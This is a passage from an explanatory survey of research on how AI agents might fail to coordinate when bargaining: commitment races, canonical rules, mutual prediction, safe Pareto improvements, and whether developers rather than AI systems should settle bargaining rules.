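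One agent could avoid a clash by looking at the other's program before choosing its own. But the other agent may expect an agent that looks first to give way, and may write its program to demand more from any agent that has looked. The first agent would then have to choose between a safe but worse deal and a risk of conflict, and it could choose not to look.

It could instead write a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands are incompatible. This has the same weakness, because the other agent can write a program that demands more from programs of this kind. Neither method is available to agents who cannot observe each other at all.

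Agents who reason alike might also make compatible demands without seeing each other's choices, by each treating its own choice as evidence of the other's. A canonical rule would help most here. DiGiovanni doubts that agents would be similar enough for this to work. Even two agents with the same decision theory may differ in how they model the problem, what evidence they have and which parts of it they notice.

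Some of the conflict that people might blame on the lack of a canonical rule would happen even with one. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that agents may have reasons to reject every even-handed division, not only to disagree about which one is best. For example, if North expects South to back down, North may demand 80 even though both agree on what would be fair.

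### Could agents predict each other well enough?

Much of bargaining theory assumes that rational agents will play a Nash equilibrium, which requires them to predict each other correctly. DiGiovanni thinks this assumption is especially doubtful when agents have a reason to remain ignorant of each other's programs. He proposes that researchers ask what agents would plausibly believe about each other and work out what each would do given those beliefs.

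One defence of equilibrium is that agents can learn from each other's past behaviour, and some theorems show that rational players who do this will end up close to an equilibrium. DiGiovanni answers that past dealings may have involved lower stakes and that the other agent has probably revised its beliefs since then, so it is unclear how to extrapolate from them to a new and much more important decision. The defence is weaker still for agents who have never interacted, because they have no past dealings to learn from.

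A defender could also say that rational agents can predict each other by examining their own reasoning. DiGiovanni thinks a more realistic picture has several groups of rational agents, whose members can predict one another but not members of other groups. If so, a rule could seem canonical to everyone in one group and still fail when they deal with agents from another.

Safe Pareto improvements give some grounds for optimism. Macé (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, expects them to give sufficiently transparent agents an incentive to avoid catastrophic failures. But DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that agents are not guaranteed to adopt them.

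The claim that rational agents never fight seems too strong because it assumes they predict each other correctly, even though they may have a reason not to find out more. But none of these arguments shows that conflict is likely. DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases and denies that clashing demands are inevitable.

### Should people leave the problem to AI systems?

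Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that it would be unsafe to let future AI systems work out how to bargain with each other, even if more capable agents are better at bargaining. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war even though both regarded it as a catastrophe and each would probably have preferred complete surrender. In Torges's view, greater intelligence on both sides would not have guaranteed peace, because intelligence alone does not determine which of many acceptable agreements to choose. It also does not ensure that both sides form the same beliefs about private information. One side may think a threat is genuine while the other thinks it is a bluff, and both may have started from reasonable assumptions.

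The danger is greater when developers build their systems separately, because a system usually learns to deal with partners like those in its training. Torges compares this to differences between human cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Western university students usually offer an average of between 42% and 48% of the money. In fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25% to 57%. Other studies have found somewhat less cooperation between members of different cultures than within one culture, but Torges notes that distrust of strangers could explain this just as well as different ideas of a fair offer could.

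By the time AI systems are capable enough to examine the problem, their training may already have given them fixed preferences about how to bargain. Even if it has not, they will have to bargain over which rule to use, which Torges describes as "incompatibility problems all the way down". They might still agree on a rule by discussing which axioms are reasonable, but nothing guarantees that training will produce systems willing to do so.

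Torges thinks developers may be better placed to solve the problem because they know less about whom each rule would favour. Suppose one rule would give a developer's system 60 and another would give it 40, while a conflict would give it nothing. A developer that knows which rule is which has a reason to hold out for the better one, but a developer that has no idea expects 50 from either and can readily accept both. The developers could then agree to train compatible systems, or build a single system together.

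This argument is weaker if one developer already expects to have the more powerful system, since that developer may be able to tell which rules would favour it. A developer far enough ahead could choose first and leave the others to adapt, which would at least avoid a mismatch. In a close race, each developer may have to commit to a way of bargaining before knowing what the others have chosen, and Torges concludes that they might fail to coordinate.
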